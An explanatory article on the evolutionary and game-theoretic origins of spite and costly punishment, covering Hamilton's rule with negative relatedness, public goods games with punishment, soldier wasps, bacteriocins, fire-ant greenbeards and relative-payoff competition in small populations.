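# The evolutionary and game-theoretic origins of spite and costly punishment

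## What counts as spite and what counts as punishment

In evolutionary biology, spite is an act that harms the recipient and lowers the actor's own lifetime reproductive success. Economists use the word for acts that harm someone else and lower the actor's own final payoff, usually money won in an experiment. Costly punishment is a related behaviour in which someone gives up part of their own payoff to reduce another's in response to what that other did. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes spiteful acts as rare among animals and surprisingly common among people. Punishment is also more common in humans than in other species, though *Punishment* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019) lists cleaner fish and vervet monkeys among the animals that do it.

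Natural selection should remove behaviour of this sort. Individuals who put themselves at a disadvantage to harm others should leave fewer offspring than those who don't, and genes that incline them to do so should become rarer. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton (1964) observed in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* that, with very few exceptions, the mathematical models of selection then available ruled out any trait that on average disadvantaged its bearers. If those models were complete, species would show nothing more social than mating and parental care. Hamilton explained self-sacrifice by noting that the beneficiary may be a relative who carries the same genes, but harm has no obvious beneficiary.

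Explanations of spite and punishment differ over who benefits from the harm. It may be the relatives of the individual who inflicts it, or that individual, who gains standing among rivals or makes later threats more credible. Punishment may also benefit a whole group because its members cooperate better, or benefit the punisher because the target behaves better afterward. Distinguishing these explanations requires careful definitions, because biologists and economists have used "spite" and "altruism" in several incompatible senses.

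### The four kinds of social act

Hamilton sorted social acts by whether they raise or lower the actor's fitness and whether they raise or lower the recipient's. Fitness here means the number of offspring that survive to adulthood.

| | Recipient gains (+) | Recipient loses (−) |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains (+)** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses (−)** | Altruism | Spite |

Hamilton named selfishness and altruism in 1964 and added spite in 1970. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) proposed "mutual benefit" for the remaining category, behavior that benefits both actor and recipient, because "mutualism" already meant cooperation between species.

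West and colleagues classify a harmful act as selfish or spiteful by its effect on the actor's reproductive success over its whole lifetime. If a bird exhausts itself driving a neighbour away but then raises more chicks on the vacated ground, it has behaved selfishly, because the later gain makes up for the earlier loss.

Counting young at the wrong stage of life leads to the same mistake. Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter (2006), in *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism*, separate fecundity, the number of young produced, from fitness, which also depends on how many of those young survive competition. They imagine four adults with two young each, in a place where only four young can grow up. If survival is a matter of chance, each adult can expect one surviving offspring. If one adult gives up one of its young to destroy both of a neighbour's, five young remain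 for four places, and each has a four-in-five chance of surviving. The attacker can then expect 0.8 survivors, the victim none and the two bystanders 1.6 each. The act is spite because it lowers the attacker's fitness as well as the victim's.

If the attack had cost only half an offspring on average, the attacker would have 1.5 young among 5.5 competing for four places, and could expect about 1.09 to survive. The attack would be selfish, because the attacker would produce fewer young than if it had left its neighbour alone, but more of them would grow up.

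Biologists have mistaken selfish behaviour for spite. Several had suggested that animals hold territories larger than they need in order to shut others out, and had called this spiteful. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) re-examined the model behind this idea in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*. A larger territory reduces the number of young its owner produces and takes resources from the neighbours, but it also reduces the competition that the owner's remaining young will face. Earlier analyses had credited this benefit to the whole population, including the owner, and so overlooked the owner's share. Once Patel and colleagues credited that share to the owner, the oversized territory turned out to be selfish.

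The bystanders in the four-adult example gained 0.6 of an offspring each, which together balances the losses of attacker and victim. Lehmann and colleagues show that gains and losses balance whenever a population stays at a constant size, so an act that is spiteful towards some individuals is necessarily altruistic towards others. If the individuals that gain tend to carry the attacker's genes, the tendency to attack may spread despite the attacker's loss. Hamilton's rule is the inequality used to weigh these gains and losses.

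West and colleagues measure costs and benefits in absolute terms, across the population, and object to measuring them only relative to the individuals the actor interacts with. Someone who loses 1 to make a neighbour lose 3 gains 2 relative to that neighbour but is still 1 worse off. On the definition above this is spite, unless the relative gain later brings the actor something of value, such as a mate or a breeding place, as it often does where rivals compete locally for a fixed number of places.

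### Why a trait spread, and what its bearer wants

The fourfold table classifies effects, not motives, and much confusion comes from reading motives into it. The zoologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished how a behaviour works from why it persists, using an example that West and colleagues retell. Black-headed gulls carry broken eggshells out of the nest because they respond to light, egg-coloured objects with frilly edges. The habit persists because predators then find fewer broods. The two explanations are compatible.

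Punishment raises the same two questions of how and why. West and colleagues cite brain-imaging work in which people who punished non-cooperators showed activity in the dorsal striatum, a region involved in reward. This explains how people are moved to punish, since punishing feels satisfying, but not why human brains came to take satisfaction in it. The reason has to be that punishers, or their relatives, did better on average over evolutionary time.

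A vengeful person may want only to see an enemy suffer, and may carry a trait that spread because enemies learned to keep away. Such a person has a *spiteful preference*, meaning that they value another's loss for its own sake, whatever it does for their other aims. The resulting behaviour may still be selfish in Hamilton's sense. Conversely, a bacterium can harm both itself and its rivals without wanting anything. Watson and colleagues call the behaviour "evolutionary" spite and the motive "psychological" spite; here the word spite on its own always means the behaviour.

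Watson and colleagues also use motive to separate spite from punishment. In their view, a punisher harms the target to change what it does next, whereas a spiteful person wants the harm itself. They illustrate this with two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to take away a partner's access to food after the partner had stolen from them. Capuchin monkeys did so whenever the partner had more, however the partner had got it. It is reasonable to interpret the chimpanzees' behavior as punishment and the capuchins' as spite, but the experimenters observed what provoked the animals and had to infer what they wanted.

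In humans, researchers can compare how the same person behaves in different situations. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017) did this in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both with nothing, so refusing a mean offer hurts the proposer at the refuser's own expense. Refusers who also paid to punish people for treating a third party badly were generous in other games, while refusers who did not punish such mistreatment behaved selfishly in other games. A refusal alone therefore does not show which kind of person made it.

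Researchers also disagree about the evolutionary reasons people punish strangers they will never meet again. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* (Espín, Brañas-Garza and colleagues, 2022) sets out two rival accounts. In the first, punishment enforces norms that serve the whole group, and it spread because groups that had it did well. In the second, punishment evolved to deter mistreatment of oneself and one's allies, and it misfires in laboratory experiments where there are no future interactions to influence. A participant's anger is compatible with either account.

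### What counts as punishment

The classic biological definition of punishment comes from Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoffrey Parker, and Raihani and Bshary break it into three parts. An individual cheats, lowering a partner's payoff. The partner accepts a temporary loss in order to reduce the cheat's payoff. The cheat then behaves more cooperatively towards the punisher, who ends up better off. Because the punisher gains in the end, punishment by this definition counts as selfishness in Hamilton's table.

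Costly punishment, as defined at the outset, is broader. It requires a provocation and a cost to the punisher, but leaves it to the evidence whether the target reforms or the punisher benefits. It still excludes costless ways of getting even, such as declining to help a cheat next time. Raihani and Bshary also exclude these, because a response that costs nothing needs little explanation. The provocation need not be a wrong. Jensen (2010), in *Punishment and spite, the dark side of cooperation*, points out that punishment can deter free riders, who share in a common benefit without contributing to it, but can equally intimidate others into doing almost anything.

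*Altruistic punishment* is costly punishment of free riders that benefits others and brings the punisher no material gain. West and colleagues object to the term. They argue that punishment may be selfish (the punisher's own group cooperates more), altruistic (the target goes on to cooperate with the punisher's relatives) or spiteful (the target was competing with those relatives), and that researchers should find out which it is before labelling it. Their objection is fair in biology, but the term is defensible in economics if it refers only to payoffs within an experiment. In that sense, a participant who pays to punish and goes home with less money has punished altruistically, however the disposition to punish affected the participant's ancestors.

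### The public goods game

Much of the evidence on punishment comes from one experimental design, the *public goods game*, in which contributing to a shared pot helps the group but costs the contributor. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, used a standard version. Four players receive 20 tokens each and decide, simultaneously and anonymously, how many to put into a group project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, contributors or not. A player who contributes *g* tokens therefore earns

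20 − *g* + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four).

Each token a player contributes returns 0.4 to that player, a net loss of 0.6, and 1.6 to the group as a whole. If each player contributes either everything or nothing, the earnings are as follows.

| Full contributors | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

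Everyone prefers the first row to the last. Yet whatever the others do, a player who switches from contributing to keeping gains 12 tokens.

Biologists describe the long-run outcome using the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, a concept John Maynard Smith made central to the field. Once such a strategy is common, no rare alternative can displace it. In a game between pairs, where E(S, T) is the payoff of strategy S against strategy T, S is stable if for every alternative T either E(S, S) > E(T, S), or the two are equal and E(S, T) > E(T, T). The rare newcomer must do worse against the established strategy or, if it does equally well there, must do worse against its own kind than the established strategy does. The same comparison applies to groups of four. In a population of full contributors who meet in random groups, a rare free rider earns 44 against their 32 and spreads, so contributing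 is not stable. Free riding is stable because a rare contributor among free riders earns 8 against their 20 and disappears.

The punishment version adds a second stage, in which players see what the others contributed and may assign each of them up to ten deduction points. Each point costs the punisher one token and removes three from the target. Free riding in a group of contributors gains 12 tokens, so four points cancel the gain and a fifth turns it into a loss. If three contributors assign two points each, the free rider's earnings fall from 44 tokens to 26, below the 32 available for contributing, and each punisher's fall from 24 to 22.

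In a population where everyone contributes and spends two tokens punishing any free rider, a rare free rider earns 26 tokens instead of the 32 it would earn by contributing, so free riding does not spread. A rare player who contributes but never punishes also earns 32, because there is nobody to punish. The punishing strategy therefore resists free riders but fails the strict test of stability. When a free rider appears, a contributor who leaves the punishing to others keeps 24 tokens, while the punishers keep 22. Researchers call such a contributor a *second-order free rider*. Free riding also remains stable when punishment is available, because a lone contributor who spent two tokens punishing each of three free riders would finish with 2 tokens, while each free rider would finish with 22.

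With the three-to-one ratio, a single contributor who spends all ten points on a lone free rider ends with 14 tokens, and so does the target. Each token spent closes the gap between them by two but puts the punisher one token further behind each of the two contributors who did not punish. Each token also lowers both the punisher's payoff and the average payoff of the three rivals by one, so the punisher's *relative payoff*, the first minus the second, does not change. Whether punishment in this game looks like a way of getting ahead therefore depends on which rivals the punisher compares themselves with.

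Punishment is harder to call altruistic when a game is repeated. Herrmann and colleagues kept the same four people together for ten rounds. A free rider who reforms and contributes 20 tokens in the next round brings every other member 8, enough to repay a punisher who spent 5. Punishing in the early rounds may therefore profit the punisher. It is altruistic in the economic sense only when the punisher cannot gain from it later, as in the last round or in experiments where nobody meets the same partner twice.

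Players can also spend points to punish people who did not exploit them. Herrmann and colleagues call it *antisocial punishment* when the target contributed as much as the punisher or more. The comparison is with the punisher's own contribution, not the group average, so the category includes free riders who punish a generous player or another free rider. Revenge is one plausible motive, but players seeking it had to guess who had punished them, because the experimenters did not tell them.

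## Harming rivals to help relatives

In the example of the four adults, each bystander could expect 0.6 more surviving young after the attack than before it. Suppose the bystanders are the attacker's close relatives and the victim is not. The attacker leaves fewer descendants but its relatives leave more, so copies of its genes may become more common. Hamilton's theory of *inclusive fitness* makes this precise by adding up an act's effects on everyone's reproduction, including the actor's own, and weighting each effect by how closely that individual resembles the actor genetically.

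### Hamilton's rule with the signs reversed

According to *Hamilton's rule*, selection favours a social act when

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of surviving offspring the actor loses by acting, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Full siblings in an outbred species usually have an *r* of one half, so an animal that gives up one offspring to help a sibling spreads its genes if the sibling gains more than two.

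When an act harms its recipient, *b* is negative. Since *c* is still positive, *rb* can exceed *c* only if *r* is negative too. For example, selection favors giving up 1 unit of fitness to make a victim lose 3 only if the actor's relatedness to the victim is below −1/3.

Negative relatedness sounds impossible to anyone who thinks of *r* as the probability that two individuals inherited the same gene from a common ancestor, because a probability cannot fall below zero. Hamilton himself did not believe in 1964 that selection could favour spite. He changed his mind, as Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001), in *Spite*, recount, after discussions with the population geneticist George Price. Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, explains that relatedness is a comparison with an average:

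*r* = (*p*<sub>recipient</sub> − *p*<sub>average</sub>) / (*p*<sub>actor</sub> − *p*<sub>average</sub>)

The *p* terms are the frequencies of the actor's gene in the recipient, in the actor, and on average in the population. A recipient that carries the gene at the average frequency has a relatedness of zero, and one that carries it at a lower frequency has a negative relatedness. When a negatively related individual fails to reproduce, whoever takes its place is more likely to carry the gene, so the gene spreads.

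Hamilton measured relatedness against the average of the whole population. In a large population a stranger is almost exactly average, so *r* is close to zero and selection favors harming one only if doing so barely reduces the actor's own fitness. He saw scope for spite only in tiny populations, where small numbers alone make *r* noticeably negative, and he dismissed it as the "final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree."

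Gardner and West (2004), in *Spite and the scale of competition*, argued that Hamilton's condition was less restrictive than he thought. Relatedness should be measured against the average among the individuals that compete with one another for food, mates or space, and these may be a small and closely related fraction of a huge population. The *scale of competition* is the extent to which individuals compete within their local group rather than across the whole population. When competition is local, relatedness to a neighbour can be strongly negative, however large the species.

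### Where the freed resources go

Suppose a caterpillar contains a large brood of insect larvae and too little food for them all. Half the larvae are genetically identical clone-mates, and the other half are strangers, unrelated to them. If each larva competes only with others in the caterpillar, half of a clone-mate's competitors are clone-mates (similarity 1) and half are strangers (similarity 0). Its average similarity to its competitors is therefore 0.5, and its relatedness to a stranger is (0 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −1. If nine tenths of the brood are clone-mates, the average is 0.9 and relatedness to a stranger is (0 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = −9.

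The stranger is just as similar to the actor in the second brood as in the first, but the food goes to different recipients. Suppose a clone-mate gives up its chance of becoming an adult to kill some strangers, and the survivors take over all the food that the dead would have eaten. In the brood that is half clone-mates, the clone recovers half of the actor's share, so it loses only 0.5 of an adult when the actor dies. It gains 0.5 of an adult for each stranger killed, so the sacrifice benefits the clone if the actor kills more than one.

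In the brood that is nine tenths clone-mates, the clone recovers 0.9 of the actor's share when the actor dies, so it loses only 0.1. Each stranger's death gives the clone 0.9 of a share, nine times that loss. If a larva died for a one-in-nine chance of killing one stranger, its clone would therefore break even on average.

All this depends on the survivors in the same caterpillar getting the food. If the freed resources go to the population at large, the clone-mates receive almost none of them. Let *k* be the fraction of clone-mates in the group and *a* the fraction of competition that is local. The average competitor's similarity to the actor is then *ak*, and relatedness to a stranger in the group is

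*r* = −*ak* / (1 − *ak*)

| Share of competition that is local | *r* when half are clone-mates | *r* when nine tenths are clone-mates |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1 | −9 |
| Half | −0.33 | −0.82 |
| One tenth | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

If half of a larva's group are its clone-mates and a tenth of competition is local, the larva would have to kill 19 unrelated larvae to make up for its own death, and if no competition is local, no number would be enough.

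Local competition, which favours spite, works against altruism. An animal gains little by helping its neighbours raise more young if those young then compete with each other for the same few places. Gardner points out that models of spite had often assumed local competition without highlighting it, which obscured the reason for their results.

### Harm that benefits a third party

In 1975 the biologist E. O. Wilson proposed another way for spite to evolve, which does not require negative relatedness. He reasoned that a harmful act could spread if it helped a relative of the actor enough to make up for the losses. Foster and colleagues express this as a three-party version of Hamilton's rule. Selection favours the act if the third party's gain, weighted by its relatedness to the actor, exceeds the actor's loss plus the victim's loss weighted by the victim's relatedness to the actor. Relatedness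 here is the ordinary kind and can be positive for both the victim and the third party.

Honeybee workers, for example, eat many of the eggs that other workers lay. Workers do not usually mate, but their unfertilised eggs can develop into males. Foster and colleagues put a worker's relatedness to another worker's son at 0.15 and to a son of the queen at 0.25. If the colony rears one more of the queen's sons for each worker's son it loses, the egg-eater's gain is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. Because the egg-eater is effectively sterile, eating the egg barely reduces her own reproduction.

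Biologists call harm to a negatively related victim *Hamiltonian spite* and harm that selection favors because a third party benefits *Wilsonian spite*. The honeybee case can be described either way. Gardner notes that if the males compete for food within the colony, a worker's son is less related to the egg-eater than the average male there, and so is negatively related to it. The caterpillar case also fits both descriptions. The calculation with the caterpillar's food followed Wilson by counting what the clone-mates gained, while the relatedness of −1 describes the same act in Hamilton's terms. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that the two names describe a single process. Gardner reserves the Wilsonian label for acts that help relatives in some direct way as well as reducing the competition they face.

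### Wasps that grow up to kill

Spite proved difficult to find in nature. Foster and colleagues list a dozen or so cases that others had proposed, such as western gulls that kill their neighbours' chicks without eating them, and judge that the aggressor probably benefits in nearly all of them. An animal that can still breed may benefit later from the harm it did, and field observers can seldom rule that out. Sterile insects and bacteria that die in the act are better candidates because they cannot reproduce afterwards.

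The parasitic wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* has broods much like the imaginary one. In the simplest case, a mother lays one female and one male egg in another insect. Each egg divides into many identical embryos, and at least several hundred adults emerge. A minority of the larvae become soldiers with enlarged jaws, which never moult and die when their siblings finish eating the host. A soldier gives up all its reproduction, so it clearly lowers its own direct fitness.

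Soldiers in polyembryonic parasitoid wasps are mostly or entirely female, and they preferentially kill their brothers. Gardner, Hardy and colleagues modelled why in *Spiteful Soldiers and Sex Ratio Conflict in Polyembryonic Parasitoid Wasps* (2007). A female shares all her genes with her clone-sisters but only some with her brothers. Females also contribute twice as much as males to the ancestry of later generations, because male wasps develop from unfertilised eggs and have no fathers. In the model, a sister counts four times as much as a brother if all mating is outbred and the sexes are equally numerous. When all competition takes place inside the host, a female's relatedness to her brothers, measured against her average competitor, is −1.

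Sisters gain less from killing brothers as males become rarer, because each remaining male can expect more mates and so is worth more to them. With outbreeding, females gain nothing from further killing once males make up only a fifth of the brood. The mother would favour equal numbers of each sex, and the males would favour a brood that is two thirds male. If brothers and sisters mate only with each other, the conflict disappears, because a few males can fertilise all the females and the whole family does best with only that many.

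Gardner and colleagues used the model to test another explanation, that the soldiers defend the brood against the larvae of other parasitic species. The model predicts that most soldiers will be male if their main role is defence, and female if it is to change the sex ratio. Most are female. Males also seem to hide from the soldiers in the fat tissue of the host's abdomen, and in some broods only 10% of the emerging adults are male.

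The soldiers may still both kill relatives and help with defence. Those that develop early specialise in attacking members of their own species, and those that develop later are more involved in defence. In *Intragenomic conflict over soldier allocation in polyembryonic parasitoid wasps*, Rautiala and Gardner describe the soldiers' function as a continuing source of controversy. The sex bias is good evidence that conflict between brothers and sisters shaped the caste, but it does not show that every soldier's function is to kill relatives.

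Giron, Dunn and colleagues (2004) reported in *Aggression by polyembryonic wasp soldiers correlates with kinship but not resource competition* that soldiers distinguish degrees of kinship, attacking less often as relatedness rose. Aggression did not vary with the intensity of competition for food. That result is compatible with the scale-of-competition argument, which requires that competition was local over evolutionary time, not that each soldier adjusts to how much food is left.

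Giron and Strand (2004), in *Host resistance and the evolution of kin recognition in polyembryonic wasps*, later studied the cue that soldiers use to recognise kin. It appears to be a membrane that surrounds each developing larva. Soldiers' attacks depended on relatedness when the larvae had their own or transplanted membranes, but not when the experimenters had removed the membranes.

Giron and Strand also point out that, in theory, larvae with common markers would meet many others like themselves and escape attack, so common markers should spread until every larva has the same one and recognition fails. Something else must therefore maintain the variety of markers, and they look for an explanation in the wasps' struggle against the host's resistance.

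In a later experiment, reported in *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp*, Dunn, Dunn and colleagues (2014) found the reverse of the 2004 correlation. If soldiers sometimes attack closer relatives more, aggression does not simply increase with genetic distance, and the 2004 correlation is not enough on its own to establish spite. The evidence from soldiers killing their brothers in mixed broods does not depend on that correlation, because there a soldier only has to tell males from females.

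### Bacteria that poison their neighbours

Bacteriocins are toxins that bacteria release, mainly against other members of their own species. Making them takes energy, and in *Escherichia coli* and many related bacteria the producing cell has to die to release them. Its clone-mates are immune because they carry another gene, close to the toxin gene, whose product disarms the toxin. The toxin reaches all nearby cells but harms only those without the immunity gene.

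In Gardner's model of these toxins (formula in the table above), selection does not favour the toxin if competition is global, and favours more of it as competition becomes more local. As clone-mates become more common, each stranger's death benefits them more, but there are fewer strangers left to kill. Multiplying the size of the negative relatedness by the share of neighbours who are strangers combines these effects. With half of all competition local, the product is 0.05 when a tenth of the neighbours are clone-mates, 0.17 when half are, and 0.08 when nine tenths are. Spite should therefore be most common in groups of intermediate relatedness, whereas altruism should usually become more common as relatedness rises.

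Inglis, Roberts and colleagues tested both predictions in a disease-causing bacterium (*Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*). Strains that reduce their own fitness to harm others did better when competition was local than when it was global, and better at intermediate than at high relatedness. This is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the wasp findings, because the experimenters set the conditions instead of inferring them. The experiment does not show how local competition usually is among bacteria outside the laboratory.

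Gardner also applied the model to infections. Bacteria that spend resources on poisoning each other grow more slowly and so do less damage to the host. A host should suffer least when an infection contains an intermediate proportion of clone-mates, because that is when the bacteria poison each other most. Earlier theories had predicted that damage would either steadily fall or steadily rise as the bacteria became more closely related.

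### Ants that kill queens without the right gene

In the wasp and bacterial cases, most genes of the harmer's clone benefit together, but negative relatedness can also concern a single gene. Hamilton imagined a gene that gave its carriers a visible mark and made them notice and favor others who had it. Richard Dawkins later pictured the mark as a green beard, so biologists call such genes *greenbeards*. Gardner and West (2009), in *Greenbeards*, point out that a greenbeard may spread either by helping carriers or by harming non-carriers.

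In the red fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*, a gene called *Gp-9* comes in two forms, *B* and *b*. Laurent Keller and Kenneth Ross reported in 1998 that workers with one copy of each form kill queens that have two copies of *B*, which they recognise by smell and behead. Two copies of *b* are lethal, so every queen the workers spare has one copy of *b*, as they do.

If a fraction *p* of a population carries a greenbeard gene, a carrier's relatedness to a non-carrier at that gene is −*p*/(1 − *p*). The formula is the same as the one for clone-mates under fully local competition because carriers, like clone-mates, take over a share *p* of whatever the victims lose. In a simplified model with one copy of the gene per animal, Foster and colleagues calculate a relatedness of −0.25 when a fifth of the population carries it and −4 when four fifths do.

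A harming greenbeard is therefore weakest when it is rare. If each attack loses the attacker *x* offspring and the victim *y*, selection favours a gene whose carriers attack only non-carriers when *p* exceeds *x*/(*x* + *y*). If the attacker loses 1 and the victim loses 4, selection favours the gene only if more than a fifth of the population already carries it, and a new mutation starts far below that. Gardner's answer again depends on the scale of competition. Only a few queens compete within a colony, and *b* may by chance be common among them even if it is rare everywhere else.

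The workers' sterility makes the threshold easier to meet, because a fitness cost near zero puts the threshold near zero too. But it also makes the ants a marginal case of spite as defined here, since a worker that cannot reproduce has no offspring to lose by killing a queen. Foster and colleagues count acts with no fitness cost to the actor as a weak form of spite, so the killing meets their definition. The soldier wasps meet both definitions, since a female embryo that becomes a soldier might otherwise have become a breeding adult.

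Gardner and West doubt that greenbeards matter much in humans. An individual with the mark but not the behaviour would receive the same treatment from other carriers without losing fitness by performing the behaviour, so such cheats should take over. Gardner and West expect to find greenbeards mostly in microorganisms, where a single gene can produce both the mark and the response to it.

### Is it altruism towards the survivors?

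Because spite towards some individuals is always altruism towards others, Lehmann and colleagues regard which description to use as a matter of taste. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose that in the earlier brood, where half the larvae are clone-mates, one of the clone-mates dies killing three strangers.

If the killing is counted as spite, the recipients are the three victims. Relatedness is −1 and *b* is −3, so *rb* is 3, which exceeds the cost of 1. If it is counted as altruism, the recipients are the survivors, who share four portions of food. Half of them are clone-mates, so their average relatedness, measured against the victims, is 0.5. The benefit is 4, so *rb* is 2, which also exceeds 1. The two products differ, but they always lead to the same conclusion about whether selection favors the killing, and both equal the cost if and only if the larva kills one stranger.

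Gardner and colleagues derive both the spiteful and the altruistic versions for the wasps from a single inequality and call the choice between them semantic. They still prefer the word spite, partly because the altruistic version has to measure everyone's relatedness relative to the victims, which is hard to interpret. Their other reasons are practical. Local competition promotes harming and hinders helping. Harming and helping also respond differently to relatedness, as in the bacteria. Many circumstances favour helping all one's neighbours, but it is extremely hard to find any that favour spite towards them all.

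Krupp (2013) also defends the distinction in *How to distinguish altruism from spite*, even for populations where one individual can gain only if another loses. Krupp would classify harmful acts by their immediate effects alone. Patel and colleagues object that this would count many acts that eventually benefit the actor as spite, such as holding the oversized territories discussed earlier.

Lehmann and colleagues raise a different challenge, about who counts as the actor. They treat all the offspring of one parent as a single unit, since the offspring carry the parent's genes. Counted this way, a toxin that kills every lineage except the producer's own is selfish, because the producer's lineage benefits overall. However, the cell that produces the toxin still dies, and spite raises the question of how selection could favour such a cell. Counting by lineage answers that question but doesn't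 show that it was mistaken. With either way of counting, the toxin spreads when enough of the resources it frees go to bacteria that carry its gene.

### Must the actor recognise its relatives?

Patel and colleagues hold that spite cannot evolve unless the harm falls more heavily on less similar individuals. They measure the actor's genetic similarity to those it harms (*Q*<sub>1</sub>) and to the bystanders who benefit (*Q*<sub>2</sub>), counting the actor in neither group. Relatedness to the victims is then

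*r* = (*Q*<sub>1</sub> − *Q*<sub>2</sub>) / (1 − *Q*<sub>2</sub>)

An actor that harms its neighbours at random is on average as genetically similar to its victims as to bystanders, so *r* is zero. The harmful behaviour can then spread only if the actor itself benefits, which makes the behaviour selfish.

An organism can help its relatives by harming rivals without recognising either. A bacterium that releases a toxin does not identify its victims, but the toxin spares those that carry the immunity gene. *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside insect cells and passes from mother to offspring, has a similar effect. When an infected male mates with an uninfected female, the bacteria in him ruin her eggs, but infected females are unaffected. The bacteria in males lose nothing by this because they cannot pass to the next generation, and their clone-mates in infected females benefit when uninfected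 females have fewer young.

Spite requires animals to tell victims from relatives, but that is not enough. Lehmann and colleagues modelled animals that harm only newcomers born in other groups. Each group has a fixed number of adults, and some of the young move to another group before competing for a place. In groups of five, where attackers lose 15% as much as their victims, harming newcomers is selfish if fewer than about 19% of the young move, because the attacker's own family wins enough of the vacated places to make up for the loss. Between about 19% and 35%, the attacker's family loses overall, but related families in the group gain enough for the behaviour to spread, which makes it spite. Above 35%, the benefits go too often to strangers, and selection no longer favours the harm.

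In some species of fig wasp, the males hatch, mate and die inside a single fig, so competition among them is about as local as it could be. They fight over the females with jaws that can cut a rival's head off. A model by Klaus Reinhold predicted that males able to tell their brothers from other males would fight the others even at a net cost to themselves, and Gardner classes such fighting as spite. As of 2004, when Gardner wrote, nobody had tested whether the males can make the distinction. Patel and colleagues argue that if they cannot, the fighting is better understood as extreme selfishness than as spite, since the winner has fewer rivals for the females left in the fig.

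## Harming others to come out ahead of them

A male fig wasp that kills an unrelated male has one fewer rival for the females in the fig, even if none of the surviving males is his brother. The gain is large if three males share the fig but small if fifty do. Several biologists and economists have explained spite by this kind of gain. Their explanation requires only that individuals succeed by doing better than a small number of competitors. It can apply even when the harm benefits no relatives and opponents don't give way to threats.

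### How many rivals are too many

Suppose *N* individuals compete, and one of them pays *c* to make one of the others lose *d*. The attacker's payoff falls by *c*. Since one of its *N* − 1 rivals has lost *d* and the rest have lost nothing, the rivals' average payoff falls by *d*/(*N* − 1). The attacker's relative payoff therefore rises if

*c* < *d* / (*N* − 1)

An attacker who pays 1 to destroy 6 comes out ahead among five competitors but not among ten.

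| Competitors (*N*) | Change in relative payoff, paying 1 to destroy 3 | Change in relative payoff, paying 1 to destroy 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | +5 |
| 4 | 0 | +1 |
| 5 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| 7 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| 100 | −0.97 | −0.94 |

Natural selection favours a higher relative payoff when the number of places in the next generation is fixed. If five animals have a payoff of 10 each, and their young fill five places in proportion to the parents' payoffs, each animal's young will fill one place on average. If one animal gives up 1 to destroy 6 of another's payoff, the attacker has 9, the victim 4 and the three bystanders 10 each, a total of 43. The attacker's young will now fill an average of 5 × 9/43, or about 1.05 places. Among ten animals competing for ten places, the same attack leaves a total of 93, and the attacker's young will fill only about 0.97 places on average.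 The bystanders do better than the attacker in both cases, because they benefit from the attack without giving up any payoff.

The condition is Hamilton's rule in another form. Suppose the attacker is the only carrier of a gene for attacking. The gene's frequency is 1 in the attacker, 0 in the victim and 1/*N* in the whole population, attacker included. The attacker's relatedness to the victim is then

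*r* = (0 − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*) = −1/(*N* − 1)

Because the harm *d* is a negative benefit and *r* is −1/(*N* − 1), *rb* > *c* becomes *d*/(*N* − 1) > *c*. As long as the attacker picks its victim at random, *r* stays the same however many individuals carry the gene. Hamilton expected this slight negative relatedness to matter only in tiny populations.

Patel and colleagues class such harm as selfish, like the oversized territories, because including the attacker in the average hides its own share of the benefit from reduced competition. By their equivalent condition, harm spreads if *c* is less than one *N*th of the total benefit that reduced competition brings to everyone, including the attacker. In a population of constant size, that benefit equals the total losses, which are 1 + 6 = 7 in the example. The attacker's share is therefore 1.4 among five animals and 0.7 among ten.

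The attack is still spite in the economic sense, because the attacker's payoff fell from 10 to 9. The two sides agree about when the behaviour spreads but not about what to call it. Patel and colleagues also note that male fig wasps fight much more intensely when there are fewer males in a fig. That fits the condition but does not show whether the males spare their brothers.

### Stable strategies in small populations

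Maynard Smith's test for an evolutionarily stable strategy assumes that a newcomer is too rare to affect how well the established strategy does. In a population of five, one newcomer affects everybody. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the concept to such cases. If pairs meet at random in a population of *N*, an established individual meets a lone newcomer in one encounter out of every *N* − 1. Strategy S can resist a newcomer playing T only if the newcomer does no better than the average established individual:

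E(T, S) ≤ [E(S, T) + (*N* − 2) × E(S, S)] / (*N* − 1)

In a very large population the right-hand side is almost equal to E(S, S), so a newcomer can spread only by raising its own payoff. In a small population it can also spread by lowering E(S, T), the payoff others get when they meet it. If everyone is peaceful and earns 0, a lone attacker earns −*c* and the others earn −*d*/(*N* − 1) on average, so the attacker comes out ahead when *c* < *d*/(*N* − 1), as before.

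A competitor for a prize can come out ahead of its rivals even while reducing its own earnings. Suppose four rivals compete for a prize worth 16, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total effort. If each spends 3, each can expect to earn 1, and none can earn more by changing only its own effort, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. A rival that spends 4 instead lowers its own expected earnings to 0.92, but lowers everyone else's to 0.69. If these four are the whole population, the extra effort spreads because the rival making it earns more than the others.

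At the stable effort of 4 each, the four players together spend as much as the prize is worth and earn nothing. A player who cut back to 3 would earn 0.20, but the others would earn 0.27 each. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* extends the comparison to contests that players must pay to enter. Players using the stable strategy for a finite population enter these contests more often and try harder than in a Nash equilibrium, and together they may spend more than the prize is worth.

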